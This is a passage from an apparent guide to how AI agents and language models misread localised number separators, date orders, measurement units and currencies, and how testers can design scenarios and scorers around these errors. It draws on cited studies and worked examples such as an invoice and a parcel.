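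Many Python programs use pandas to read CSV files (plain-text tables). Unless the programmer specifies otherwise, pandas treats a point as the decimal separator and recognizes no thousands separator. In a German file with semicolons between the columns, it leaves a column of amounts like 1.250,00 as text, and a later calculation will probably fail visibly. But it reads a column of whole amounts such as 1.250 and 3.400 as 1.25 and 3.4 without warning. If commas separate the columns, an unquoted 1.250,00 splits into two cells.

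Excel follows the operating system's regional settings, so the same text file can open with different numbers on two computers.

Researchers' software makes these mistakes too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a scorer that stripped commas read the Greek 114.200 as 114.2 and marked a correct answer wrong.

### Arithmetic in unfamiliar formats

Reddy and colleagues wrote 336 addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, using numbers of one to eight digits. They converted each problem into the six formats above and, separately, into 20 other digit scripts. They tested four large models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B) and five small ones. They gave the models no calculator or other tools and told them to reply only with the answer.

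The format tests had two scoring conditions. One accepted answers in any format, and the other required the format used in the question, so a correct calculation written in American notation failed if the question used another format. Requiring the question's format cut the odds of success by more than half, with the largest drops for the small models Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

An agent that enters a payment through a tool only needs the right value, so the first condition is closer to its task. The second condition is closer to writing a letter to a German customer.

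The team fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor separately changes the odds of a correct answer. A coefficient of zero means no difference from the American format, and more negative numbers mean lower odds. The last column shows the accuracy each coefficient implies for a model that gets 90% of sums right in the American format.

| Format | Coefficient | Odds compared with American format | Accuracy if American format gives 90% |
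|---|---|---|---|
| 922,436.38 | 0 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 922 436.38 | −0.991 | 0.37 | 77% |
| 922'436,38 | −1.278 | 0.28 | 71% |
| 9,22,436.38 | −1.342 | 0.26 | 70% |
| 922 436,38 | −1.460 | 0.23 | 68% |
| 922.436,38 | −2.259 | 0.10 | 48% |

The reversed European format was the hardest, with about a tenth of the American format's odds of success. But the regression estimates one penalty per format from both scoring conditions combined, so it can't show how much of the European penalty would remain if only the value were scored.

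To help the models, the researchers also tried one prompt that named the decimal and grouping symbols and another that gave two worked examples. Reddy and colleagues describe the benefit of naming the symbols as marginal, and it did not raise the odds of success above those for answering in any format. But their coefficients suggest a somewhat larger benefit, since naming the symbols roughly doubled the odds compared with the same task without the hint. Worked examples raised them about twelvefold. The examples showed models both how to read the numbers and how to write the answer, so it isn't clear which of the two helped more.

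With the European format, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mostly gave the wrong number rather than the wrong notation. The study counts these failures as arithmetic errors, but it would also count a model that read 4.359 as a little over four instead of 4,359 and then added correctly. Errors close to a factor of 1,000 would point to misread separators, but the study does not report error sizes.

Writing the sums in digits from other scripts caused larger losses. Average accuracy fell by 66 to 87% across the four large models, even though they could usually convert such numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, converted all 30 test numbers correctly in 18 of the 20 scripts. Naming the script did not help noticeably, while listing each digit's familiar equivalent helped most. The models also had to answer in the same script as the question, so the loss combines trouble reading the question with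 trouble writing the answer.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have surpassed them. A current agent would also normally use a program to calculate the sum. That removes most calculation errors, but the agent still has to give the program the right numbers.

### Why the reversed format is hardest

Language models process text in tokens, short chunks that may be a whole word or a single digit. The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes mistakes such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to the way models split numbers into tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the right, so that 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567. The report cites earlier research in which this kind of grouping improved arithmetic.

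Tokenization can't explain the gap between the American and European formats, however. GPT-4o splits 922,436.38 into 922, a comma, 436, a point and 38, and it splits 922.436,38 in the same places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses 12 tokens for a sample sum in either format. The large European penalty also remains after the regression adjusts for tokens per digit.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) supports the same conclusion on a related task. It studied one model that splits numbers mostly into single digits and another that splits them mainly into groups of three, and both showed similar patterns when comparing quantities. Splitting probably matters more for unusual symbols. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro breaks each thin space into three tokens, and many foreign digits take several tokens each.

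Rarity in training text explains part of the pattern, since the American format is by far the most common and also the easiest. But among the other five formats, rarity predicts difficulty poorly. The apostrophe format is about a third as common as the reversed European one but has a much smaller penalty, and the French format is the most common of the five but has the second-largest penalty.

Reddy and colleagues suggest a more specific cause. They say many of the strings in training text that match the European format are IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on a network, such as 192.168.100.101. Models may have learned to associate groups of digits separated by points with something other than arithmetic. If many of the matches are IP addresses, the 6.6% share also overstates how often models see real European numbers. But the researchers didn't test the idea, and IP addresses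 contain no commas. If they were the main cause, models should have more trouble with 922.436.380 than with 922.436,38.

The coefficients fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that a model strongly accustomed to the American format would find a familiar symbol with a new meaning harder than a new symbol. The European format swaps the American meanings of the point and the comma, the French and apostrophe formats change only the comma's meaning, and the format with spaces and a decimal point changes neither. The penalties shrink in that order. The Indian format is an exception. It changes neither symbol's meaning but has a larger penalty than the apostrophe format, perhaps because its digit grouping is unfamiliar. Five formats are too few to settle the question.

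### Translating numbers between languages

An agent that writes to a German customer has to change the decimal and thousands separators to keep the value the same. If it copies the English 123.456 into a German letter, the reader will take it as a number 1,000 times too large.

Early research on number translation with language models mostly avoided this problem. In *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on ten kinds of numbers in Chinese and English business text. Both languages use a decimal point, and the models translated about 99% of decimals correctly. Large units were the hardest, with average accuracy around 80%, because Chinese has a word for 100 million (亿) but none for a million or a billion. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, turned revenue of 100 billion dollars into 10 billion. Tang and colleagues also warn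 that models sometimes add commas to an employee number, as if it were a quantity. Models could make the same mistake with invoice numbers.

Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, extended this work to English and German, where the separators do change. The study tested five models small enough to run on a home computer, three of them built for translation, on sentences from the European Parliament, the European Medicines Agency and news commentary. Each number could earn one point for the right value and one for the right local format. The table gives the share of points lost when the prompt only asked for a translation and when it also included the formatting rules.

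| Model | English to German, plain | With rules | German to English, plain | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7.8% | 8.3% | 12.1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 19.7% | 17.2% | 16.7% | 14.7% |
| TowerInstruct 7B | 26.0% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 38.2% |
| SalamandraTA 7B | 56.9% | 53.2% | 69.6% | 68.8% |
| SalamandraTA 2B | 78.0% | 69.0% | 63.5% | 57.4% |

These figures measure lost points, so they don't show how often a model got the amount wrong. A model that lost 50% of its points might have got half the numbers completely wrong, or every value right in the wrong format. The Salamandra models often wrote numbers out in words, which earned no points, so some losses have nothing to do with separators. Kaye also used Babel to read the numbers, and Babel's *Number Formatting* guide warns that its number parsing "is not properly implemented yet".

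Stating the rules in the prompt helped three models with numbers and hurt two, in both directions of translation. It raised the average score across numbers, dates and times from 50.3% to 53.3%. Kaye calls this improvement significant, but by the study's own threshold it was significant only when the prompt also named the locale, such as "German (de_DE)". Asking models to work step by step lowered the average to 40.2%.

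Tang and colleagues got their best results by extracting each number from the finished translation and having a program check and replace it. A similar method scored worst in Kaye's translation study, at 26.9%, partly because the Salamandra models kept repeating an example sentence from the prompt instead of extracting the numbers. Kaye's version also passed the extracted text to a program designed for dates. For an agent, storing the value and having a program format it, as software usually does, is safer than either method because no model has to convert the notation.

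## Date formats

Swapping the day and month of a date often gives another valid date, so software usually accepts the mistake. A European supplier would write the example invoice's due date, 4 March 2026, as 04/03/2026. An agent that reads this the American way, as 3 April, schedules the payment 30 days late, and the accounting system raises no error.

### Notations and calendars

Most of Europe writes the day first, the United States the month first and Japan the year first, according to W3C's *Date formats*. Canadians sometimes put the month first too, so a Canadian address doesn't show which order a date uses. The table shows the invoice's due date in several notations.

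| Notation | 4 March 2026 | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Day first | 04/03/2026 or 04.03.2026 | Most of Europe |
| Month first | 03/04/2026 | United States, sometimes Canada |
| Year first | 2026/03/04 or 2026-03-04 | Japan, and data exchange generally |
| Compact | 04032026 or 20260304 | File names and computer records |
| Day of the year | 063/2026 | Some technical records |
| Thai calendar | 4/3/2569 | Thailand |
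| Hijri (Islamic) calendar | 15 Ramadan 1447 | Saudi Arabia and other Muslim countries |
| Chinese lunar calendar | 16th day of the first month | Traditional festivals |

W3C's *Use international date format (ISO)* recommends writing dates as 2026-03-04 for readers everywhere. Readers can tell the month from the day because almost nobody writes dates in year-day-month order.

Two-digit years add a third reading. W3C's example, 02/03/04, means 4 March 2002 in Japan, 2 March 2004 in Europe and 3 February 2004 in the United States. If the supplier shortens the invoice's date to 04/03/26, it could also mean 26 March 2004. Software also has to infer the century. dateutil, a Python library that turns text into dates, picks a year within about 50 years of the present. In 2026 it reads 76 as 1976 but 75 as 2075, so a customer born in 1975 gets a birth date in the future.

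Months in the Hijri and Chinese lunar calendars follow the moon, so a date can't be converted to either calendar just by rearranging its numbers. A Hijri year is about 11 days shorter than the standard international (Gregorian) year. Countries can also start the same Hijri month a day apart, so a tester has to specify which country's calendar applies.

### How many dates are ambiguous

A date is open to both readings only if its day and month numbers are both 12 or lower. There are 12 × 12 = 144 such dates in a year, and all of them stay valid after a swap, since every month has at least 12 days. In 12 of them, such as 02/02 and 03/03, the numbers are equal and the order makes no difference. That leaves

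12 × 12 − 12 = 132

dates with two different valid readings, or 36% of an ordinary year. The other 221 dates have a day above 12 and can be read in only one way.

The 132 dates form 66 pairs, such as 4 March and 3 April. Swapping the day and month moves a payment by at least 27 days (3 February and 2 March) and at most 323 days (12 January and 1 December). The swapped date is later if the day is the larger number, as in 4 March, and earlier if the month is larger. An earlier date may already have passed, in which case the agent might notice that something is wrong or might pay at once.

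### What can settle the reading

*Extending an Information Extraction tool set to Central and Eastern European languages* describes one traditional procedure for deciding whether the day or the month comes first in a date. The program first checks whether one of the numbers is too large to be a month. If that doesn't settle the order, it looks for a clearer date elsewhere in the document, such as 12/31/03, and applies the same order throughout. If it finds none, it assumes the day comes first.

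Checking other dates in the column usually settles the order if they are spread across the year, since the chance that five of them all have a day of 12 or lower is only about 1%. This fails for a bill that is always due on the fourth, but the interval between dates can then help. The dates 04/01, 04/02 and 04/03 are the fourth of three successive months if read day first, but three consecutive days in April if read month first. Both methods assume that whoever filled in the column kept to one order.

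A stated locale such as en-GB or en-US also settles the order of day and month, but an invoice being in English does not. A weekday usually settles it too. "Wednesday 04/03/2026" has to be 4 March, because 3 April 2026 is a Friday. In a non-leap year, a weekday settles 120 of the 132 ambiguous dates. The other 12 form six pairs in which both dates fall on the same weekday, such as 7 January and 1 July.

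Payment terms can also help identify an ambiguous due date. If an invoice is dated 02/02/2026, the issue date is 2 February whether the day or the month comes first, so with 30 days allowed, the due date is 4 March.

If an invoice gives a due date of 04/03/2026 and the agent has no address, payment terms or earlier invoices to check it against, it can't tell whether the date means 4 March or 3 April. It should ask the user and quote the date as written, because a user who sees only "due 3 April" has no chance to spot the problem.

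### How common parsers guess

Agents often use a parser to read dates, and parsers handle ambiguous dates differently. The table compares dateutil with the PostgreSQL database, each under both settings.

| Parser and setting | 04/03/2026 | 13/03/2026 | 04/13/2026 | 2026-03-04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dateutil, default | 3 April | 13 March | 13 April | 4 March |
| dateutil, day first | 4 March | 13 March | 13 April | 3 April |
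| PostgreSQL, month first | 3 April | Error | 13 April | 4 March |
| PostgreSQL, day first | 4 March | 13 March | Error | 4 March |

By default, dateutil reads the first number as the month, but it switches to day-first without warning when that number is above 12. Its source code shows that it doesn't use separators or weekday names to choose the order. It reads the German-looking 04.03.2026 as 3 April, and does the same with "Wednesday 04/03/2026", even though 3 April 2026 is a Friday. Turning on the day-first option fixes both cases but breaks the international format, so 2026-03-04 becomes 3 April. Compact dates fail more visibly because the library reads eight digits as starting with the year, so 04032026 becomes month 20 of the year 403 and produces an error.

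pandas used to pass the values in a column to dateutil one by one. Gorelli (2022), in *PDEP-4*, a proposal to change this, showed that 12-01-2000 and 13-01-2000 in the same column came out as 1 December and 13 January, with no warning. Since version 2.0, the first value has set the format for the whole column, and a later value that doesn't fit causes an error. A column in which no day is above 12 still comes out month first, however. The day-first option is not strict either, as the pandas documentation warns.

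PostgreSQL's developers removed this kind of guessing in 2003, so the database now follows a fixed setting and rejects dates that don't fit. The built-in setting is month first, but installation normally adjusts it to the computer's locale, according to postgresqlco.nf, a reference site for PostgreSQL settings. Two machines can therefore store different dates from the same text. Cramer (2023), in *Why is DATESTYLE, ordering ignored for output but used for input ?*, showed 7-8-2023 being read as 7 August under the day-first setting and 8 July under the month-first setting.

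An agent can avoid all these guesses by giving the parser an explicit format, provided it has worked out the order first.

### How well models read different formats

Most of the evidence on date formats comes from question-answering tests, because Gupta's tests of agents mixed date changes with other rewording. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) rewrote dates from existing question sets in up to ten formats per task, producing 6,500 questions. The table shows the three tasks and the results for the ten models in the paper's main comparison.

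| Task | Example | Questions | GPT-4o-mini | All ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact for a given date | Which team a footballer played for on 06/10/1990 | 3,000 | 53.2% | 9.3% to 53.2% |
| Recognise the same date | Whether 20251403 is 14 March 2025 | 1,500 | 95.7% | 88.5% to 97.2% |
| Add or subtract time | The date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025 | 2,000 | 56.7% | 23.7% to 64.7% |

Matching dates across formats was by far the easiest task, but it required only a yes or no answer, so it doesn't show that a model could write the converted date. If most of the pairs matched, a model could also have scored well by always answering yes.

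Compact strings were harder than dates with separators. On the fact-finding task, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 71.2% with DD/MM/YYYY to 61.2% with DDMMYYYY, and Llama 3 and OLMo each lost about 12 points. The figures for Qwen, Gemma and Phi are less trustworthy, because many match, to two decimals, results the paper gives elsewhere for other models or time periods. *DateLogicQA* (2024), an earlier test of 12 models, also found that clearer notation helped. Its models did best when the month was written as a word (up to 57% correct) and worst with day-of-year dates (31%).

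Bhatia and colleagues trace the difficulty to the way models split dates into tokens. GPT-4o splits 10271606, meaning 27 October 1606, into 102, 716 and 06, so no token corresponds to the month, the day or the year. They measure the damage with a score:

F = 0.10 × S + 0.10 × D + 0.05 × (N − N₀) + 0.30 × θ

S is 1 if the tokenizer splits the day, month or year, and D is 1 if the separators are lost. N − N₀ is the number of tokens beyond the ideal split, and θ measures how much the tokens differ from the ideal ones. The date above scores 0.40 with GPT-4o's tokens and 0.55 when a model splits it into single digits.

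Higher scores went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.42 across formats and −0.61 across time periods, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But the comparison pools models of very different sizes. The researchers note that models split dates that contain separators into more pieces yet read them better, which does not fit the theory well. Separators may help by showing where each number ends.

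These results don't show how often a model swaps day and month, because the scorer accepted every valid reading. In the subtraction example, it accepted both 18 November 1997, which reads 5/4/2025 as 5 April, and 17 December 1997, which reads it as 4 May. A scorer for the invoice task must accept only one reading.

Kaye's translation study also could not detect when a model used the wrong date order, since its scorer accepted both British and American order. Even so, dates proved harder to localise than numbers. The best model, Qwen3 4B, earned 81.4% of the points for dates from English to German and only 64.1% from German to English. Specifying British English and the German of Germany raised its German-to-English score for dates to 74.9% but left the other direction unchanged. English allows more ways to write a date, which may explain why naming the variety helped more in translation into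 English.

### Token splitting in other languages and calendars

A year later, a group including the same three researchers tested whether token splitting matters as much outside English. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) compared token splitting with a rival explanation, how a model represents time internally. They translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, a West African language, and wrote the dates in four formats in each of the five languages, which gave 15,000 questions. The questions involved date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. Some of the Arabic and Hausa versions used Hijri dates, and some of the Chinese versions used lunar dates.

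To see how a model represents years, the team tried to recover the year from its internal activity with a simple linear formula. The formula works well if the model arranges years roughly along a straight line, which should make it easier for it to count forwards and backwards.

Which explanation fits depends on the language. In date arithmetic, more splitting correlated strongly with lower accuracy in Hausa (−0.97) and Arabic (−0.89), but only weakly in English (−0.17). Across all three tasks, the straight-line measure correlated with accuracy at 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese, but only 0.10 in Hausa. An analysis of 285,000 answers from 19 models confirmed the pattern and found that splitting had almost no effect in English, German and Chinese.

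According to both studies, models can piece split dates back together. In the 2025 work, larger models often did so earlier in processing. Bhatia and colleagues use that result to explain why splitting does little harm in English. They suggest that widely used languages give models enough examples of split dates to learn the patterns.

The two studies conflict on how much splitting matters in English, where *Date Fragments* presented it as a general bottleneck. The 2026 study is stronger evidence on this point because it separates the effect of splitting from differences between models and between questions. It doesn't overturn the finding about compact strings, though, since every format it tested had separators or words between the numbers. Neither study proves a cause, because a model that has seen little Hausa may split Hausa month names and also have trouble understanding the questions.

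The 2026 study breaks accuracy down by language rather than by calendar, so its results show less about calendars than about languages. It does report that models split Chinese lunar dates more than ordinary Chinese ones. Its sample Gregorian formats use 3 July 2023, but its sample Hausa Hijri format uses 3 Ramadan 1445, which fell in March 2024. If a test treated these as the same date, a correct agent would appear to fail.

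Both studies tested now-outdated models without tools, so their date arithmetic scores are a poor guide to how well a current agent that can run programs would do.

### A booking error that the agent noticed

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that made a visible date error. WebForge uses AI agents to build practice websites and tasks for testing other agents. Before a task enters the benchmark, a checking agent that has the solution tries to complete it in a real browser.

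In one task, the checking agent had to book a wedding venue for Saturday, 16 May 2026. The correct total was $11,440, made up of $3,200 for the venue, $7,200 for catering and a 10% fee. The agent typed 2026-05-16 into a date field that expected the month first. The review page showed a date of 0516-02-02, a venue charge of $0 and a total of $7,920. The field probably took the digits in order, using 2 as the month, 02 as the day and the last four digits as the year.

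The agent noticed the wrong total and went back. It tried 05/16/2026, then the original format again, then the digits without separators, but the field kept the wrong date. It succeeded by typing 05/16/2026 and clicking another field, which made the page update the price. Yuan and colleagues count eight attempts in all. The format was only part of the problem, since the agent had already tried the right one.

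This error was unusually easy to catch because the year 516 is absurd, a free venue is suspicious, and the checking agent already had the correct total. An ordinary agent would have had only the first two clues. The website would not have stopped the booking, because it is designed to issue a realistic confirmation code even for a wrong date.

A date that is still valid after its day and month are swapped would leave far fewer clues. Suppose a couple wants to book a wedding venue for 9 May 2026 and the agent enters 09/05/2026 in the same month-first field. The form reads it as 5 September, which is also a Saturday. An ordinary booking site would show a normal price and a correct total, then confirm the booking for a date four months late.

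## Measurement units and currencies

Changing a unit changes the number as well as its notation. The example parcel weighs 22.95 kg or 50.60 lb, so an agent that copies the figure without converting it gets the weight wrong by a factor of 2.2. Physical units have fixed conversion rules, so a tester can calculate the correct follow-up result in advance. Currencies have no such rules, because exchange rates change daily and sellers often set a separate price for each country.

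### How units convert

Most conversions multiply by a constant. One pound is exactly 0.45359237 kg, so multiplying kilograms by about 2.20462 gives pounds. Totals, differences and averages convert the same way as single weights, and rankings stay the same. The agent can convert the weights before or after adding them up and get the same total.

When the unit comes after "per", an agent has to divide by the constant it would otherwise multiply by. Flour at 2.00 euros per kilogram costs 0.91 euros per pound, but an agent that multiplies gets 4.41 euros. For areas, the agent has to square the constant. A metre is 3.28 feet, so a square metre is 10.76 square feet.

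Temperature conversions also add an offset:

°F = 1.8 × °C + 32

A temperature of 10 °C is 50 °F, but a rise of 10 °C is a rise of 18 °F, because the 32-degree offset cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. Suppose a courier has to keep a medicine within 3 °C of 5 °C. In Fahrenheit, that is within 5.4 °F of 41 °F. An agent that converts the tolerance as if it were a reading gets 37.4 °F, which would allow anything from 3.6 °F to 78.4 °F.

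Fuel consumption needs a reciprocal. Europeans usually count litres per 100 km and Americans count miles per gallon:

miles per US gallon = 235.2 ÷ litres per 100 km

A low number is good on the first scale and bad on the second. If a company only rents cars that use at most 6 litres per 100 km, the American version of the rule is at least 39.2 miles per gallon. An agent that converts the number but keeps "at most" will choose the thirstiest cars. (British gallons are about 20% larger than American ones, so for British figures the constant is 282.5.)

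With a reciprocal conversion, converting an average gives a different result from averaging the converted values. Two cars that use 5 and 10 litres per 100 km average 7.5 litres per 100 km, or 31.4 miles per US gallon. Converting each car's figure first gives 47.0 and 23.5 miles per gallon, which average 35.3. The first average is right if both cars drive the same distance, and the second if both burn the same amount of fuel.

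| Kind of conversion | Rule | Example | What the tester has to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | y = kx | 22.95 kg = 50.60 lb | Units after "per" divide instead of multiplying |
| Factor with an offset | y = kx + c | 10 °C = 50 °F | Differences and tolerances use k alone |
| Reciprocal | y = k/x | 6 L/100 km = 39.2 mpg | "At most" becomes "at least", and averages don't carry over |

### Rounding near a limit

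Rounding the example parcel's weight from 50.60 to 51 lb puts it at 23.13 kg, over the courier's 23 kg limit.

A tester can work out how much rounding a task can stand. Rounding to the nearest multiple of s moves a number by at most s/2. With a plain conversion factor k, that is s/(2k) in the original unit, which has to be smaller than the margin m between the value and the limit:

s < 2km

For the parcel, k is 2.20462 and m is 0.05 kg, so s must be below 0.22 lb. Rounding to a tenth of a pound is safe. Rounding to half a pound gives 50.5 lb, which happens to be under the limit, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will be.

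Converting the limit can cause the same problem. Exactly converted, 23 kg is 50.71 lb. If the tester rounds both figures to whole pounds, the parcel and the limit are both 51 lb, and the outcome depends on whether the courier accepts parcels "under" or "up to" the limit. Using published limits can also change the outcome. Airlines commonly give a baggage allowance as 23 kg or 50 lb, but 50 lb is 22.68 kg, so the example parcel would be within the 23 kg limit and over the 50 lb limit.

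The simplest precaution is to pick values that have few digits in both units. Ten inches is exactly 25.4 cm, every multiple of 5 °C is a whole number in Fahrenheit, and 22.95 kg is exactly 22,950 g. If no such value is available, the tester should calculate the expected answer from the rounded figure given to the agent. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for all 120 calculation questions in *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?*

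It also helps to choose a value that a likely misreading would put on the other side of the limit. A 15 kg parcel weighs 33 lb, so an agent that ignores the unit compares 33 with the 23 kg limit and refuses the parcel. Rounding makes no difference here because the parcel is 8 kg under the limit. A tester who also wants to know whether the agent rounds too early needs the 22.95 kg parcel as well.

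In such cases, an answer's score shouldn't depend on the scorer's tolerance. Cheng and colleagues accepted answers within 2% of the correct one, which is reasonable for a calculated quantity. For the parcel, however, 2% would be 0.46 kg, so the scorer would accept a weight of 23.13 kg that the courier would reject.

### The same quantity in another unit

Recent models that calculate almost perfectly in one set of units can fail often in another. Cheng and colleagues tested this with the amount of carbon in a layer of soil, which farmers and governments report for climate accounting. Their prompt supplied a formula:

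S = C × B × d × (1 − f) × 0.1

C is the carbon concentration in grams per kilogram, B is the density of the soil in grams per cubic centimetre, d is the thickness of the layer in centimetres, and f is the share of stones by mass. S is the result in tonnes per hectare. For a stone-free layer 10 cm thick, with a carbon concentration of 20 g/kg and a density of 1.3 g/cm³, S is 26 tonnes per hectare.

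The researchers wrote 30 scenarios and changed one unit in each. They gave the concentration as a percentage, the density in kilograms per cubic metre or the thickness in metres, or asked for the answer in kilograms per square metre. Each change only moves the decimal point, but a model that puts a thickness of 0.1 metres straight into the formula gets 0.26 tonnes instead of 26.

Seven models answered every question 20 times. In the formula's own units and without stones, six were right 92.8 to 100% of the time. Across all scenarios, changing a unit lowered the accuracy of these six by 21.6 to 45.2 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, scored above 99% in the original units, but in the changed units it scored 59.5% without stones and 48.7% with them. The seventh, Mistral Medium 3.5, dropped only 1.6 points, but it scored just 58.3% on the easiest version.

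Adding stones to the soil changes the correct answer, but it lowered the scores of five of the seven models by at most 5.3 points. Rewriting the same quantity lowered those five models' scores far more.

The prompt may have made the task harder by giving the constant 0.1 and the unit of the result without specifying the input units for which the constant is meant. The same constant also works with the combination of a percentage, kilograms per cubic metre and metres. The models had evidently learned the usual units, since they scored so well at first, but they had to infer that a changed unit needed converting. Documentation that names the expected unit of each input would remove the need for that inference.

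The models also had no calculator and ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. An agent that writes a short program would probably do better, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test one. They also don't report results for each of the four changes separately, so one difficult unit could account for much of the loss.

Earlier evidence suggests that reasoning helps. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven open-weight models for facts in various units: the distance between two cities, the price of food by weight, and economic output per person in 112 currencies. When no unit was specified, the models used the one customary for the subject. They gave American food prices per pound, food prices in metric countries per kilogram, and 80% of the economic figures in US dollars.

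Asking for a different unit usually made the answers worse. The customary unit gave the best score in 28 of 35 combinations of model and dataset. The score was 100 minus the model's average percentage error, with each error capped at 100%. For food prices in countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 when asked for the price per kilogram and 29 when asked for the price per pound. Giving the kilogram price for a pound would be 120% too high and score zero, so some of the drop may come from answers that skipped the conversion. For distances, the same model lost only 4 points when it answered in miles instead of kilometres.

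The gap remained even when the language of the question matched the unit. Llama 3.3 70B scored 38 points lower when asked in Korean for figures in Korean won than it did in dollars.

Most of the loss disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, typically by recalling the fact in its customary unit and then converting it. The longer answers took more computation, up to 300% more for figures in Eritrean nakfa than for figures in dollars. These models are now old, and they had to recall the facts. An agent reading a figure from an invoice doesn't, but it should still find the figure in its original unit and then convert it as a separate step.

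### Units that change halfway

Agents often continue from a result that another program or an earlier step produced, and its unit may not be the one they need. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) asked 13 models to finish partly solved problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. In one version, the partial solution switched units without making a mistake. For example, a question about how many hours someone jogs came with a running total of 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes.

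| Model | Original partial solution | Changed units | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 2 |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 96% | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 91% | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 100% | 93% | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 77% | 20 |
| Ministral 3B | 83% | 50% | 33 |
| Average of all 13 | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 |

Each figure comes from only 100 problems, and of the 13 drops only those of GPT-4o-mini and Ministral 3B reached statistical significance.

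Some of the lost points may not be real mistakes. Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many of the questions, such as "How long will it take?", don't say which unit the answer should be in. A model that answers 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes has the duration right, but the answer key contains only the number 160. In other cases the model is clearly at fault, as when GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600 seconds to a question that asked for minutes.

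The study also inserted wrong sums into the partial solutions, which lowered scores more than changed units did, by 18 points on average. The drop was largest for small models. Gemma 3 4B lost 56 points to wrong sums and 11 to changed units, while the much larger GPT-5.2 lost 7 and 8. Large models often corrected the wrong sums. A correct figure in an unexpected unit contains no mistake to correct, which may be why size helped less with changed units.

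### Who does the conversion

Problems also arise when both the model and the software around it can convert a value. Yuan and Ramanathan (2026) encountered this problem while building the system described in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, which reads physics papers. Experiments that search for dark matter publish limits on how strongly a hypothetical particle can interact with ordinary matter. The system reads these limits off the papers' graphs and proposes them for a public collection, but a human expert must approve each one before it is added.

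Papers plot the same limit in different ways. One of them showed the square of the interaction strength, but the collection needed the strength itself, so the square root had to be taken once. Either the model or the conversion code could do this, and sometimes both did or neither did. If the graph shows 10⁻³², the correct strength is 10⁻¹⁶, but taking the root a second time gives 10⁻⁸, which is 100 million times too large. Yuan and Ramanathan report errors of about that size in curves that the model had otherwise read correctly.

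They fixed this by having the model return the values exactly as plotted and name the quantity they represent. The system then converts the values using a single reviewed list. With this change, the error for the same paper fell to about 10%. If the list has no conversion for a quantity, the system sends the paper to a person, which happened with 20 of 329 papers.

The model could still convert a value and then describe it as unconverted, so the researchers added a second check. The code now takes a root only if the numbers are small enough to be squares. In one case this prevented a millionfold error.

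The parcel's weight can be converted incorrectly in the same way. Suppose the parcel is labeled 50.60 lb and the courier's booking tool converts pounds to kilograms. If the agent converts the weight first and the tool converts it again, the booking shows 10.41 kg, and the courier accepts it. If neither converts it, the booking shows 50.60 kg, and the courier refuses it. A check for implausible weights would not catch the double conversion, because 10.41 kg is an ordinary weight for a parcel. The tool's description therefore has to specify which unit to enter and whether the tool converts it.

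It may still make sense for a model to handle conversions in some designs. Yuan and Ramanathan also built a version in which an agent handled the whole extraction, including the conversions, by writing its own code. With Claude Fable 5, it produced a sufficiently complete and accurate curve in 52.6% of comparisons, against 20.9% for the fixed procedure with the same model. In one paper, the agent used the paper's equation to turn a decay rate into an interaction strength, while the fixed procedure quoted the equation and left the values unconverted. The two versions differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the conversion rule alone, but both make one part of the system responsible for converting.

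### Exchange rates and local prices

A kilogram is always about 2.20462 lb, but exchange rates change from day to day. The example invoice for 1,250 euros comes to 1,375 dollars at 1.10 dollars per euro, 1,350 at 1.08 and 1,400 at 1.12. The tester therefore has to include the rate, its date and a rule for rounding to cents in the task. The correct amount may also depend on whether the company uses the rate from the invoice date or the payment date.

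If the agent has to look up the exchange rate, the tester can freeze the source it consults or accept a range of amounts. Bui and colleagues used a method similar to accepting a range. They converted their 2021 economic figures at average monthly rates and, for each currency, used the month that favoured the model most. This makes the test much more lenient for a currency that lost a lot of its value during the year.

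The range of accepted payments has to be narrow enough to exclude likely mistakes. An agent that forgets to convert the invoice pays 1,250 dollars, which is 9% too little, so a scorer with a 10% tolerance would pass it. An agent that divides by the rate instead of multiplying pays 1,136 dollars, or 17% too little. Any rate close to 1 makes these mistakes small. They are easier to detect in yen, because at an assumed 160 yen per euro the correct payment is 200,000 yen and the unconverted one is 1,250.

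Banks also buy a currency at one rate and sell it at another, so a customer who changes euros to dollars and back ends up with less money, whereas a weight converted to pounds and back stays the same. A test can require the original amount after a round trip only if the task uses a single rate and no fees.

Prices pose a different problem because sellers set them separately for each market. A printer that costs 200 euros in Germany may cost 199 dollars in the United States, even though 200 euros converts to 220 dollars at the example's rate. A tester can preserve the relation between the two runs by converting the German price. Using the American price instead changes the facts, so the follow-up run then needs its own answer key.

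### Relabelling a currency

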